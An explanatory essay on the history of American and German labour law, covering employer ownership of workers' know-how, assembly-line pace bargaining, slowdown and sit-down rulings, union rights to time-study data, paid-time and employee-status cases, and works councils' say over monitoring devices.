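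### How employers came to own know-how

Taylor told the House committee that the first principle of scientific management was "the deliberate gathering in" by managers of traditional knowledge that had been "in the heads of the workmen". The employer's right to direct work was enough to let a time-study man write down how a machinist did his job. Courts became involved when workers patented something or took what they knew to a competitor.

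The legal historian Catherine Fisk follows these disputes from 1800 to 1930 in *Working Knowledge* (2009). Early in that period, judges generally treated a craftsman's skill as his own, to use wherever he went next, and an invention belonged to its maker, even if he made it at work. Over the century, judges increasingly read the employment contract as giving employers rights that nobody had written into it.

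The shop right was the most modest of these. In *McClurg v. Kingsland* (1843), Harley, a Pittsburgh foundry worker, had invented a better way to cast iron rollers. He had experimented in his employers' foundry at their expense, and they had raised his wages as a result. After he left, he patented the method and sold the patent to others, who sued the foundry for using it. The Supreme Court held that the foundry could keep using the method without paying, though the buyers still owned the patent and could charge everyone else. In 1896 the court applied similar reasoning to an employee of the government's Frankford Arsenal who had patented several machines that the arsenal had built with its own labour and materials.

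Trade secret law protected knowledge that nobody had patented. In *Peabody v. Norfolk* (1868), a Massachusetts court stopped a machinist from helping a competitor use his employer's process for making jute cloth, which he had promised in writing to keep secret. Later judges did not always require a written promise. When the chemical company du Pont sued Masland, a former employee who planned to make artificial leather, the Supreme Court in 1917 based the case on the confidence the company had placed in him. Workers could still take their general skill and experience with them, but the line between skill and secret was often unclear, and a worker who misjudged it could face an injunction.

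Under the hired-to-invent rule, employers could get the patent itself. In 1886 the Supreme Court had refused to give a plough company the patent of a man it employed partly to devise better ploughs, because he had never agreed to hand it over. The Court ruled for the employer in *Standard Parts v. Peck* (1924). Peck had signed a contract in 1915 to develop a process and machinery for making the front spring of Ford cars, for $300 a month, a bonus if he finished within four months, and $10 for each percentage point he cut from the company's direct labour. The contract did not mention patents. An appeals court allowed the company only a shop right, but the Supreme Court gave it the invention, reasoning that it had hired and paid Peck to produce exactly this.

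The rule had limits. In 1933 the Supreme Court let two government scientists keep their radio patents because their job had not been to make those inventions, and left the government with a shop right. But employers could avoid this outcome by requiring new employees to sign over future inventions, as large companies increasingly did.

### Who gained from each doctrine

Accident law was a trade between workers and employers. Unions and employers both testified at legislative hearings, and each side got something it valued, though non-union workers paid for part of their gains through lower wages. Judges made the law on know-how in separate lawsuits, usually between a company and a former employee or the competitor that had hired him. Unions had no part in these cases, and most of the gains went to employers.

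The hired-to-invent rule gave the employer the whole patent, but compensation replaced at most about two thirds of an injured worker's lost earnings, so workers still carried much of the loss from accidents. This weakens the argument that an employer who pays for the accidents and the failed experiments might reasonably claim the successful ones. Peck at least had a contract that rewarded him for results, while other inventors depended on what their employers chose to pay.

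Neither doctrine limited the right to direct work. A company could set whatever pace it liked if it paid for the injuries, and American regulators did not try to control the strain of repetitive work directly until much later. Neither doctrine helped the skilled labourer whose method ended up on Taylor's instruction cards, either. He had seldom invented anything he could patent, and once the company had written down how he worked, it could teach the method to a lower-paid worker.

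## Assembly-line speed and American collective bargaining

Taylor had to pay people extra to meet his times, because a machinist could ignore the instruction card and work at his own speed. In 1913 Henry Ford's engineers at the Highland Park plant in Michigan began keeping workers in one place and moving the car past them, with each person doing one small operation. By early 1914 the labour needed to assemble a chassis had fallen from about twelve and a half hours to about an hour and a half. Ford paid by the day and didn't need piece rates, because anyone who worked slowly held up the line. So many people quit in 1913 that the company had to hire more than three times as many workers as it employed. In January 1914 it roughly doubled basic pay, to $5 a day for those who qualified. Other car makers soon copied the line.

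Workers used the term "speed-up" for two practices. One was running the line faster with the same staff. Going from 60 to 66 cars an hour, for example, cuts each worker's time per car from a minute to about 55 seconds. The other was cutting staff without slowing the line. If managers keep the line at 60 cars an hour, remove one worker in eleven and spread that person's operations among the other ten, each of them has 10 per cent more to do in the same minute.

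### The sit-down strike and the 1935 Act

Leon Henderson, who led a federal inquiry into the car industry, reported in early 1935 that workers everywhere complained of having to produce more in the same time with fewer people. He thought this speed-up was the most likely cause of serious unrest. Unrest broke out at General Motors (GM) on 30 December 1936, when members of the United Automobile Workers (UAW) in Flint, Michigan, stopped work in two of the company's body plants and stayed inside, which kept the company from running the plants with replacements. GM's factories depended on one another for parts, so a few thousand people could halt most of its production. The governor of Michigan refused to have the National Guard evict the strikers, and GM settled on 11 February 1937, after 44 days.

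The strikers got little practical help from the law. In July 1935 Congress had passed the National Labor Relations Act, often called the Wagner Act, which gave most private-sector employees the right to organise, strike and take other joint action for "mutual aid or protection". Employers had to bargain with a union that most of the workers had chosen, and a new agency, the National Labor Relations Board, could order them to do so. But many employers ignored the Act, expecting the Supreme Court to overturn it. The Court upheld it in April 1937, two months after the GM strike ended.

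The Act set no limit on pace. It required employers to negotiate over pay, hours and "other conditions of employment", and the Labor Board and the courts came to read that phrase as covering workloads and production quotas. Pace thus became a mandatory subject of bargaining, meaning that an employer must negotiate with the union before changing it. If honest bargaining ends in deadlock, the employer may go ahead with its own proposal, and the union may strike.

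### The bargain over production standards

During the strike the UAW demanded that managers and union committees jointly set the speed of production in every GM plant. GM never agreed, and the contract that followed in March 1937 left standards with local management but allowed the union to challenge them afterwards. This was the first binding rule on line speed at a large car maker. It came 24 years after Ford's first moving line, or about 17 years after such lines came into wide use, if that is dated to around 1920.

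The arrangement survives in the UAW's *GM 2023 National Agreement* (2023), which still requires standards based on "fairness and equity", consistent with quality, efficiency and "the reasonable working capacities of normal operators". The next sentence gives local management full authority to settle such matters. GM may not run an assembly line faster than its staffing allows to gain extra output or make up for breakdowns. When a plant begins to build more of a model that takes longer to assemble, managers must adjust the work, the number of people, the spacing or the speed. When tools or methods change, managers may retime only the elements of an assembly job that the change affects. Hoxie found in 1915 that employers used such changes to cut rates without breaking a promise, which this rule largely prevents.

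A worker who thinks a standard is unfair can challenge it in stages.

1. The worker complains to the supervisor. A union committee member examines the job, and the supervisor or time-study person must supply the facts, including a written list of the work elements if the union asks for one.
2. If they still disagree, the worker files a grievance, which the supervisor must normally answer within ten working days.
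3. The union has three working days to appeal. Up to three people from each side then meet, and higher management answers in writing within five working days.
4. An appeal committee of two union and two company representatives considers the case.
5. If at least five days of negotiation at that stage fail, the national union may authorise a strike, after giving the company five working days' notice.

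A neutral umpire makes the final decision on most other grievances at GM. The umpire may decide whether managers followed the procedure on standards, but not whether a standard is fair. The union may strike over that question during the contract, a right that most American unions give up in exchange for arbitration. A GM worker who thinks the pace is unfair therefore depends on the union's willingness to strike.

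In return, the union promises to prevent sit-downs, slowdowns and any other restriction of output, and GM may discipline workers who take part. Workers had won their 1937 contract through sit-downs. Two rulings soon made sit-downs and slowdowns risky for workers without a contract as well.

### Sit-downs and slowdowns lose protection

Less than a week after the GM strike ended, a union lodge began a sit-down at Fansteel Metallurgical in North Chicago. According to Peters, in *National Labor Relations Board v. Fansteel Metallurgical Corp*, most employees had joined the lodge by then, but the company still refused to bargain with it. The strikers occupied two main buildings until officers drove them out with gas, and Fansteel dismissed them. The Labor Board ordered the company to take them back.

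The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that order in *Labor Board v. Fansteel Metallurgical Corp* (1939). It held that seizing the factory was good cause for dismissal even if Fansteel's earlier violations of the Act had provoked the strike, and that people who had helped the occupiers could not claim their jobs back either. The Court also refused to enforce the Board's order to bargain, because after the dismissals and new hiring there was no reason to think that the union lodge still had a majority.

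The slowdown case, Elk Lumber, involved far fewer people. Pairs of workers loaded timber onto railway cars for a piece rate that brought them about $2.70 an hour. The company then changed the loading method and put them on a flat $1.50. Output fell from an average of one and a half cars a day per pair to one, which the men said was a fair day's work for the new wage and matched other plants nearby. The company asked them for suggestions and promised to report back on practice at another mill, but never did. It then dismissed them without warning. In 1950 the Labor Board unanimously upheld the dismissals, calling the slowdown "so indefensible" as to justify them.

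The company's grievance looks weaker than the ruling suggests, because pay had fallen by 44 per cent and output by a third. If the men worked the same hours as before, the labour cost of loading a car was about a sixth lower after the slowdown than under the old piece rate. The company's better argument was that its improvements should have made loading quicker. Boggs, in *Elk Lumber Company*, notes that even before the change, pairs had loaded two or three cars on days without interruptions.

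*The Slow-Down, an Unprotected Concerted Activity*, an unsigned 1951 note in the *Yale Law Journal*, attacked the decision soon afterwards. Until then the Board had protected partial strikes, in which workers stay on the job but refuse some of their orders, though appeals courts repeatedly overruled it. In 1940 the Board protected a slaughter gang whose union had told them to schedule 185 cattle when the company ordered 190. But the men at Elk had disobeyed no order, because the company never told them what output it wanted. The Board defined a slowdown as deliberately working at a rate that the employer found unsatisfactory and that was lower than the workers could have managed. Under that test, anyone who deliberately works below their limit is at risk if the employer is dissatisfied.

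The note argued that the law should treat slowdowns like complete strikes, since Congress had defined "strike" in 1947 to include a concerted slowdown. The employer could then have locked the workers out or replaced them, but not punished them. This objection to the ruling is strongest for workers without a union. A contract can ban slowdowns in exchange for something else, as the UAW's did, but the men at Elk had no contract and got nothing for losing the right. The ruling also pushed them toward a full strike, which poorly organised workers could seldom afford. The Board's view has some force as well, since an employer who pays by the hour can hardly plan production if the workers privately decide how much to do in an hour. American employers may still dismiss workers for a collective slowdown.

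### A disputed job time

Workers could not lawfully settle a dispute over pace by slowing down, so they had to win it with evidence, most of which the employer held. The NLRB's *Otis Elevator Co* (1953) records one such dispute in unusual detail. The company had installed a new machine for taping coils at its plant in Yonkers, New York, and on 25 September 1950 the union filed a grievance against the time allowed for the job.

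Otis measured work in "units". One unit was the work that an average trained employee would do in a minute without extra effort, after an allowance for rest. A worker who produced 480 units or fewer in an eight-hour day earned the ordinary wage, and anything above 480 earned a premium. The contract promised that an average experienced employee could earn at least 25 per cent more with extra effort, which meant producing 600 units. The coil tapers said they could not reach even 480, and the company replied that they weren't trying.

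The shop steward and the foreman failed to agree, and so did the officials above them. The grievance then came up at about seven weekly committee meetings, for between fifteen minutes and an hour and a quarter each time, and at one special meeting. Managers brought the job's file, and one of them later testified that the union people "were just flabbergasted" by the amount of material. On 8 February 1951 the company refused the union's request to bring in its own time-study man, and on 15 May it refused a later request for copies of the file. The grievance was still unresolved two years after the coil tapers complained.

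With the file, the two sides might have settled the dispute fairly quickly. Suppose the company's observer had timed each coil at 2 minutes, judged that the operator was working at 90 per cent of normal speed, and so reduced the time to 1.8 minutes. He then added 15 per cent for rest and delay, which made each coil worth 2.07 units. An operator needed 290 coils a day to earn the full premium, but even the hardest workers managed only 261, which made 540 units and a premium of 12.5 per cent. The union's expert checks the list of elements and finds no time for changing the roll of tape, which takes a normal operator three minutes after every fifteen coils. Adding that time, with the same allowance, raises the standard to 2.3 units per coil. The same 261 coils now make 600 units and earn the promised 25 per cent, and the union withdraws the grievance.

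The company's judgement about speed would have been harder to check. If the operator had been working at a normal pace, with the tape change already included in the 2 minutes, the correct standard would also have been 2.3 units. The file would not have shown this, because the 90 per cent was one man's opinion of how fast another was working, and the union would have had to watch the job to test it.

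### The right to the data

The Labor Board decided in January 1953 that Otis had to hand over the data and let the union make its own study. That November, the Second Circuit agreed about the data in *National Labor Relations Board v. Otis Elevator Co* (1953) but refused to let the union's expert in. The judges thought the union could learn the rest by interviewing its members.

The same appeals court took a different view thirteen years later. Fafnir Bearing, a ball-bearing maker in Connecticut, set more than 10,000 new piece prices a year. In 1963 it gave the UAW all its time-study data on four disputed jobs. Kermit Mead, who ran the union's time-study department, found a 5 per cent "adjustment factor" that the company could not explain and, on one job, a pace rating of 90 per cent that he could not check. Fafnir refused to let him time the jobs. It argued that the contract gave the union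 no such right, and that an arbitrator could carry out a study if the dispute got that far.

Kaufman (1966), in *Fafnir Bearing Company v. National Labor Relations Board*, rejected both arguments. The union's right came from the Act, and the contract had not clearly given it up. The union also needed its own study to decide whether going to an arbitrator was worthwhile, and by refusing one the company was making it play "blind man's bluff". The court said the Otis case was different because the judges there had not known whether the company's data would be enough. A union can insist on its own study only when the study is essential and will not unduly disrupt production, and a company that could prove serious disruption might still win. In 1969 the Board's similar ruling against General Electric survived an appeal, according to the NLRB's *General Electric Co* (1969).

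The UAW told the court that its time-study department had examined more than 2,400 disputed jobs between 1962 and 1965. The department found half the grievances unjustified and dropped them, and settled 99 per cent of the others without arbitration. These are the union's own figures, and they don't show how much the companies conceded. Still, the union was checking its members' grievances rather than automatically backing them. At Fafnir, workers filed 86 piece-rate grievances in 1961, fewer than one for every hundred new prices. Most of the prices may have been acceptable, or workers may have thought challenging them wasn't worth the trouble.

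### How unions used time study

Access to the data helped only unions that knew how to use it. *The Tools of Management* (Khovanskaya, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2019) describes three tactics found in six union manuals from 1942 to 1967.

The first was data transparency. Unions let the company choose its method but demanded the original time studies, explained in plain language. Where they had no legal right to the data, they surveyed their members' wages and had union engineers work out how the pay system operated.

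Unions contested wages by looking for mistakes in employers' time studies. A UAW manual told representatives to check whether the notes were good enough for someone else to repeat the study, whether the listed elements of the job followed one another without gaps, and why the observer had thrown out any readings. Employers had an incentive to discard slow readings as abnormal, and the manual advised that fumbling or dropping a part was no reason to discard a reading, since it would happen again. Unions timed jobs themselves only as a last resort, because the work was tedious and expensive. The UAW also called time study a "crooked yardstick" that would not measure any better in the union's hands, and described a study by its own engineers as an open compromise with principle.

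The third tactic, selective participation, was a refusal to help managers decide. One electrical workers' manual compared two answers a steward might give a member who was denied a higher grade: that "we" had decided against it, or that the steward had tried to get it and the company had refused. A steward who gave the first answer would take the blame. For similar reasons, the manuals warned locals against accepting time-study training at the company's expense, and the Yonkers union had turned down such an offer from Otis.

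Khovanskaya and colleagues point out that published manuals record what union leaders wanted people to do, which may differ from what happened on the shop floor. The tactics needed money and staff. In the 1940s and 1950s unions had both, because the law helped them keep large, dues-paying memberships, but managers usually still had far more engineers. Relying on experts could also separate union officials from their members.

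### What stayed with management

Employers never had to bargain over everything. In 1964 the Supreme Court held that the Fibreboard company should have bargained before replacing its unionised maintenance workers with a contractor. Justice Potter Stewart agreed but, in a separate opinion that two other justices joined, tried to define the limits of the duty. He wrote that an employer did not have to bargain over decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control", such as investing in labour-saving machinery. But he counted the amount of work expected in the working day among the obvious conditions of employment.

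Later courts relied heavily on Stewart's opinion. Under his approach, a company can install a moving line without negotiating, but it has to negotiate over how much work each person on the line must do. In practice the two decisions are hard to separate, because engineers settle much of the workload when they design the line, and workers can file a grievance only after it is running.

### Lordstown, 1972

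GM built its Vega, a small car meant to compete with imports, on a highly automated line at Lordstown, Ohio. The line could turn out about 100 cars an hour, which left each worker about 36 seconds per car instead of the more usual minute. In October 1971 GM put the plant under its assembly division, which merged departments, cut several hundred jobs and gave the remaining workers extra operations. The line ran no faster, so the dispute was over a speed-up that came from adding work to each job.

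Workers filed more than 5,000 grievances. Many also refused the added operations and let unfinished cars go by. GM accused them of sabotage, disciplined some and repeatedly sent shifts home early. About 97 per cent of those who voted in early 1972 backed a strike, which began in March and lasted about three weeks. GM restored most of the lost jobs and withdrew many of the penalties, but it kept the fast line and its right to reorganise the work again. Workers at Norwood, also in Ohio, struck for nearly six months that year over a similar reorganisation and won much less.

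Some scholars see the system as a real check on pace. In 1941 the economist Sumner Slichter argued that unions and managers were building a body of workplace law, which he called "industrial jurisprudence", and Lordstown can be read as an example of it. The contract let workers strike lawfully over workloads, and the strike brought jobs back. Lordstown's workers could reopen the question of workload themselves, without the act of Congress that arsenal workers had needed to end stopwatch timing.

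Others see a bargain in which unions gave up control. The law professor Katherine Stone argued in 1981 that the image of a self-governing workplace hid the inequality between the two sides and legitimised it. The UAW had asked for joint control in 1937 and settled for a right to object. Managers could redesign every job in a plant within weeks, but the union had to contest the results job by job. Its members had to meet the new standard in the meantime because the contract barred slowdowns. Khovanskaya and colleagues note that legal protections for unions could also be interpreted as a way to subdue militant workers.

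Stone's side has the better evidence on who decided workloads. GM's contract explicitly gives local management that authority, and nothing at Lordstown changed this. Slichter's side is right that workloads could still come down, at least where a strike was expensive for the company. GM needed the Vega in 1972 and could more easily do without Norwood's output. German works councils later gained the power to block some management decisions before they take effect, which the UAW had failed to win.

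The system also covered only some workers. About three quarters of the American labour force had no union in 1950, and today about 94 per cent of private-sector employees have none. Workers without a union have the right to protest together about pace, but no contract clause on standards and no right to see the time studies. The rule from Elk Lumber also applies to them in full.

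## Paid minutes and employee status: US wage law in 1946 and 1947

Most American workers had no union to bargain over their pace, but from 1938 many had a federal law that governed pay for their time. The Fair Labor Standards Act set a minimum wage and required time and a half for overtime, which from 1940 meant hours beyond 40 a week. Employers had to keep records of hours, and a worker who won a claim for unpaid wages could collect double the amount. The Act did not restrict how a company directed work or organised the day, as long as it paid for the time.

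The Act did not define "work", so nobody could be sure which minutes an employer had to pay for. It also protected only employees, and it defined an employee as someone whom an employer employs, which left unclear who qualified. Time clocks had been common in large factories since about the 1910s, roughly 25 years before the first federal rule on paid time. The Supreme Court ruled on paid minutes in June 1946 and on employee status in June 1947.

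### Fourteen minutes at a pottery

The Mt. Clemens Pottery Company in Michigan employed about 1,200 people in a plant a quarter of a mile long. Workers had 14 minutes before each shift to punch a time clock, walk to their benches and get ready. The company paid them from the next quarter hour after they punched in until the last quarter hour before they punched out. A worker who punched in at 6:46, went to lunch at 12:14, came back at 12:46 and left at 4:14 had 8 hours and 56 minutes on the clock and was paid for 8 hours.

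Seven workers and their union sued to be paid for the missing 56 minutes a day. The trial judge awarded them $2,415.74, reasoning that pieceworkers who were ready early were unlikely to have waited for the whistle to start work. An appeals court rejected this inference as guesswork. In June 1946 the Supreme Court considered each type of disputed time separately in *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.*

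- Early production: the evidence showed that production started on schedule, so the company owed nothing extra for it.
- Waiting: the workers had not proved that they had to arrive early or that the spare minutes were not their own.
- Walking: this was work, but only for as long as the shortest route took at an ordinary pace. Estimates ran from 30 seconds to 3 minutes each way, and a few were higher.
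- Preparation: greasing arms, putting on aprons and switching on machines was also work, and took 3 or 4 minutes at most.

The Court counted the walk because its length depended entirely on how the company had laid out the plant. The company therefore had to pay for it "regardless of contrary custom or contract". Employers could still ignore trifling amounts of time under the *de minimis* rule. The Court also made claims easier to prove when an employer had not kept proper records. Workers then needed only enough evidence for a reasonable estimate, which the employer had to disprove.

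Justice Harold Burton dissented, joined by Felix Frankfurter. He thought the disputed time might average less than five to ten minutes a day, and that recording it would be more trouble than it was worth, especially in small firms. He thought the simple solution was to allow for these activities in the rate of pay, which unions could negotiate.

### How minutes became billions

Suppose a worker earns $1.00 an hour and the company already pays her for 40 hours a week, so any further time is overtime at $1.50 an hour, or 2.5 cents a minute. The table compares ten unpaid minutes a day, about what the Court's reasoning might allow, with the 56 minutes the pottery workers demanded. It assumes a five-day week, a 50-week year and a state law that let workers claim for the previous three years.

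| | 10 minutes a day | 56 minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Overtime owed per week | $1.25 | $7.00 |
| Overtime owed per year | $62.50 | $350 |
| The same, doubled | $125 | $700 |
| Three years, one worker | $375 | $2,100 |
| Three years, 1,200 workers | $450,000 | $2,520,000 |

Unions across the country filed claims of this kind. They became known as "portal-to-portal" suits after two cases in which the Court had made mining companies pay for travel between the mine entrance, or portal, and the coal or ore face. During the winter *Time* magazine put the total claimed at $1.3 billion, including $200 million from Bethlehem Steel. The federal district court in western New York reported in *Holland v. General Motors Corporation* (1947) that federal courts had counted 1,515 cases by 31 January 1947, with claims totaling about $5.79 billion. In that district alone, 72,674 people were suing.

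These were the sums demanded, and many of the suits would have failed. In Buffalo the car workers' union sued Bell Aircraft for $4 billion, but *Time* reported that somebody had written "billion" instead of "million". If the official total still included that error, the correct total was about $1.8 billion. Either way, the claims were large enough to frighten companies. *Portal to Portal* (Papers Past, 1947), a newspaper report of Senate evidence, put the claims against the twelve largest aircraft makers at $461 million, more than the companies' liquid assets.

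Union leaders were alarmed too. Lee Pressman, the chief lawyer of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, had worked on the pottery case, but he called the sums "fantastic" and said local lawyers had "gone hog-wild". He feared that Congress would respond by weakening the whole wage law. The American Federation of Labor told its unions to withdraw their suits and bargain instead. The steel and car workers dropped eight claims worth nearly $8 million because their contracts with the companies already allowed for travel time. But courts had held that a private settlement did not end an employer's liability, so the unions could not remove the threat on their own.

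### Congress cancels the claims

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1946. The *Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947* became law on 14 May, eleven months after the pottery decision. It did four main things.

1. It cancelled existing claims unless a contract or custom at the workplace had made the activity payable, and it barred courts from hearing the rest.
2. It freed employers from paying in future for walking to the place where the main work happens, and for activities "preliminary" or "postliminary" to that work, again unless a contract or custom required it.
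3. It set a two-year time limit on wage claims and required each worker who joined a group suit to consent in writing.
4. It protected employers who had relied in good faith on an official ruling, and let judges waive the doubling of back pay for employers who had tried to obey the law.

The time limit and the waiver affected every kind of wage claim. If the worker in the table had a claim for ten minutes of ordinary production work, she could now recover at most two years of back pay, and a judge could refuse to double it. Together, these limits would reduce her recovery from $375 to $125.

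Congress gave its reasons in ten findings. It said the Court had disregarded long-established customs and contracts, creating liabilities "immense in amount and retroactive in operation". Paying them would ruin many employers, cut employment and give workers windfalls for activities that nobody had expected to be paid for separately. Congress also expected the government to lose money, because companies would claim tax refunds and charge more for war contracts.

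The case for cancelling the old claims was strong because employers could not adjust wages they had already paid, the Act doubled whatever they owed, and state time limits varied widely. The judge in the General Motors case upheld the cancellation partly because neither side had expected payment for these activities before 1946. He also reasoned that Congress could take away rights that existed only because Congress had created them. Nearly every other district court that had considered the question by then agreed.

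Fear of ruin does not explain the second provision, because employers could have planned for the cost of future minutes by lowering hourly rates, moving the time clocks or shortening the walk. Burton's argument about the rate of pay is a better defence. It holds for workers whose wages are high enough to include the extra minutes, but not for the lowest paid. A worker on the minimum of 40 cents an hour who worked eight paid hours and ten unpaid minutes earned $3.20 for 490 minutes, or about 39 cents an hour. The threat was also smaller than it had looked in January, because in February the trial judge dismissed the pottery case, ruling that the remaining minutes were too few to count.

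President Harry Truman signed the bill with some misgivings. In his *Special Message to the Congress Upon Signing the Portal-to-Portal Act* (1947), he wrote that Congress intended "principal activities", the work an employer must always pay for, to include any work of consequence, no matter when in the day the worker did it. He expected the courts to stop employers from avoiding payment by shifting work to the start or end of the day.

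Part of the pottery ruling survived. Coffield PLC's *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co*, a law firm's summary, notes that the Supreme Court reaffirmed the rule on proof in 2016, in a case against Tyson Foods. The *de minimis* exception also remains, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits it to uncertain periods of a few seconds or minutes that an employer cannot practically record. The exception should therefore be harder to use where software logs every scan.

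### Security checks at the warehouse

Jesse Busk and Laurie Castro packed Amazon orders in Nevada warehouses for a staffing company, Integrity Staffing Solutions. To prevent theft, the company made them empty their pockets and pass through metal detectors at the end of each shift. In 2010 they sued, alleging that this took about 25 minutes a day, mostly spent waiting in line, and that the company could have shortened the wait by adding screeners or staggering shifts. For someone working five days a week, 50 weeks a year, that adds up to about 104 hours a year.

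An appeals court sided with the workers because the employer required the security checks and benefited from them. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Integrity Staffing Solutions, Inc. v. Busk* (2014). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that workers must be paid for an activity outside their main work only if it is "integral and indispensable" to that work, meaning an intrinsic part of it that they cannot skip. Under earlier rulings, battery-plant workers had to be paid for showering off toxic chemicals and meatpackers for sharpening their knives, but poultry workers did not have to be paid for waiting to put on protective gear. Integrity Staffing had hired people to fetch and pack goods, which they could have done without the security checks.

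Thomas's reading fits the statute fairly well, since Congress plainly meant to overturn a decision that rested on the employer's control of the time. His reading is narrower than Truman's, but the Labor Department took a view similar to Thomas's in 1951, while Truman was still president. It said that employers did not have to pay workers for time spent being searched at a rocket-powder plant.

As a result, an employer can order workers to do something without paying them for the time it takes. If the company had to pay for time in the queue, it would have a reason to hire another screener. The Court said that arguments about shortening the wait belonged in collective bargaining, but no union then bargained for workers in Amazon's American warehouses. Some states are stricter. Pennsylvania's supreme court ruled in 2021 that the state's wage law requires pay for time spent in such checks.

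### The beef boners and the test of employment

Before 1942 the Kaiser Packing Company's slaughterhouse in Kansas City, Kansas, had one hourly worker who boned beef as part of his job. When the Army began ordering boned beef, Kaiser signed a contract with an experienced boner named Reed. Under it, Reed would recruit other boners, who would be his employees and under his complete control, and Kaiser would pay him by weight. Reed left after about a year, and the arrangement passed to one boner after another. For most of that time the boners split the money equally.

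If the boners were independent contractors, Kaiser owed them no overtime. Courts had usually decided who was an employee by the control test, under which a worker is an employee if the person paying has the right to direct how the work is done as well as what the result should be. Teple (1949) explains in *The Employer-Employee Relationship* that judges developed the test for accident cases, to decide whether one person should be liable for another's carelessness. Teple, a lawyer at the federal agency responsible for social security, saw no reason to use it to decide whom a wage law should protect. The trial judge in the boners' case held that they were contractors and thought their way of sharing the money was perfectly fair.

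The Supreme Court disagreed in *Rutherford Food Corporation v. McComb* (1947), decided a month after Truman signed the Portal-to-Portal Act. It judged the boners' status by "the circumstances of the whole activity", not by the contractor label. Carcasses reached the boners on the company's overhead rail, each man cut off a section, and company employees took the meat away. Kaiser set no hours, but the boners had to keep up with the number of cattle slaughtered, and the manager came through many times a day to complain about meat left on the bones. They owned only a hook, a knife, a sharpener and a leather apron, and they had no business that could move as a unit to another slaughterhouse.

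Kaiser hardly needed to give orders about speed because the flow of carcasses largely set the pace, much as the moving line did at Ford. A court that looked only for a supervisor's instructions could easily have missed this control.

The Court's approach became known as the economic-reality test. *United States v. Silk* (1947), a social security case decided the same day, listed five things to weigh: the degree of control, the worker's chance of profit or loss, the worker's investment, the permanence of the relationship, and the skill required. A week later, in *Bartels v. Birmingham*, the Court put it more simply, describing employees as people who "as a matter of economic reality are dependent upon the business". Control counts under this test but doesn't decide the outcome by itself, as the three groups of workers in the June cases show.

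| Workers | Control over the work | What the workers supplied | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef boners | No fixed hours, but they had to keep up with the slaughtering | Hand tools | Employees |
| Coal unloaders | They came when they pleased and could work for others | Hand tools | Employees |
| Removal truckers | They hauled only for one company and followed its dispatchers | Trucks, running costs and helpers | Contractors |

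The removal truckers took more orders than the coal unloaders, but they lost because they had put much more of their own money into the work. Four justices disagreed, or at least wanted a lower court to re-examine the facts. The test protects people who bring little except their labour. It is less reliable for someone who buys expensive equipment and then depends on one company for work, a problem that returned with drivers who use their own cars for app companies. The control test was no more predictable. Teple found that courts had classed taxi drivers, home workers and salesmen as employees in some cases and contractors in others.

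### Who got a quick answer

Congress overturned the pottery ruling in employers' favor after eleven months, and it acted almost as quickly on *Silk*. In November 1947 the Treasury proposed to write the *Silk* factors into its tax regulations. Congress then restored the older common-law test for social security, overriding Truman's veto on 14 June 1948, just under a year after *Silk*.

Workers waited longer than employers for changes in the law. On the day he signed the Portal-to-Portal Act, Truman asked Congress to raise the minimum wage from 40 cents an hour to at least 65. Congress did not pass an increase until October 1949, though it then chose 75 cents. Unions had also begun campaigning against employers' accident defences more than four decades before New York passed its compensation law.

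Part of the difference is that one short statute can cancel a court ruling, while workers' compensation needed a new system of payments. But the arsenal stopwatch ban was a single paragraph in a budget and still took more than three years after the strike, so that cannot be the whole reason. Few of the workers' demands had conditions as favourable as employers had in 1947, when the potential losses fell on many large employers at once and on the Treasury, employers' allies controlled Congress, and union leaders also wanted the suits to stop.

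Congress did not override *Rutherford*. The ruling exposed employers to much less back pay than the pottery case did, and the wage law's wording was unusually broad. The Act defines "employ" to include "to suffer or permit to work", a phrase that lawmakers took from state child labour laws. Courts still apply the economic-reality test to federal wage claims.

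## Germany: works councils, line pace and monitoring devices

American wage law set which minutes an employer had to pay for but left the employer to decide how to run the workday. West German law gave elected worker representatives a share in some of those decisions, a right called codetermination. On certain matters, a company may not act until the representatives agree or a neutral board decides instead. Since 1972 those matters have included devices that monitor workers, and German courts now apply the 1972 wording to AI.

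### The works council

The right belongs to the works council (*Betriebsrat*). Its history goes back to 1916, when a wartime law required essential firms with 50 or more employees to have elected committees, which had only a consultative role. Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, the research foundation of the German unions, traces the present system to the Works Council Act of 1920. The Nazis abolished the councils, West Germany restored them in 1952, and Willy Brandt's coalition of Social Democrats and liberals gave them much wider powers in the Works Constitution Act, which took effect in January 1972.

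The main rules are in the Federal Ministry of Justice's *Works Constitution Act* (2001), an English translation of the Act as later amended. Employees may elect a council in any establishment with at least five permanent staff. A workplace with up to 20 employees elects one representative, one with 300 elects nine, and one with 8,000 elects 35. Everyone aged 16 or over can vote, in a secret ballot every four years. The council represents both union members and non-members. Employees don't have to elect one, and only about two in five private-sector employees have a council.

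Many members of a works council belong to a union, but the council itself is not one and may not organise a strike against the employer. In return, it has legal powers that American unions had to fight for case by case. The employer must give it full information in good time and show it the documents it needs, whereas the union at Otis Elevator spent more than three years getting a file of time studies.

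The council's powers vary by subject. The employer must inform and consult it about new buildings, machinery and working procedures, but makes the final decision. Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*, a guide for companies investing in Berlin, says that the employer needs the council's agreement to act on the fourteen matters listed in section 87(1) of the Act. These include the start and end of the working day, piece and bonus rates, and monitoring devices. The speed of work is not on the list. A council can influence pace where workers earn piece rates, because job times determine their pay, but it has no general veto over the pace of workers on a fixed wage.

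### How the device rule works

Number 6 on the list gives the council a say when an employer wants to introduce or use "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance" of its staff. For example, the council at a warehouse with 300 employees would have a say if the employer wanted to give its pickers scanners that log every item they collect.

1. The company checks whether the scanner counts as a technical device. It does, because the scanner itself records the work. Taylor's stopwatch does not count. In 1994 the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment cases, held that a supervisor who times work with an ordinary stopwatch is doing the monitoring himself.
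2. The company negotiates with the nine-member council over what the scanners record, who sees it, how long the company keeps it and whether managers may use it to discipline anyone. The result is a works agreement, which binds the company directly. Workers cannot sign away their rights under it unless the council consents.
3. If the talks fail, either side can call in a conciliation board. Each side names the same number of members, say three, and they agree on a neutral chair, often a labour judge. If they cannot agree, the labour court appoints one. The company pays for the board.
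4. The board first votes without the chair. If the vote is three to three, the members discuss the matter again, and this time the chair votes too. The award replaces the missing agreement. It might allow the scanners but limit managers to team totals and require the company to delete names after two weeks.
5. Either side has two weeks to argue in court that the board exceeded its powers.

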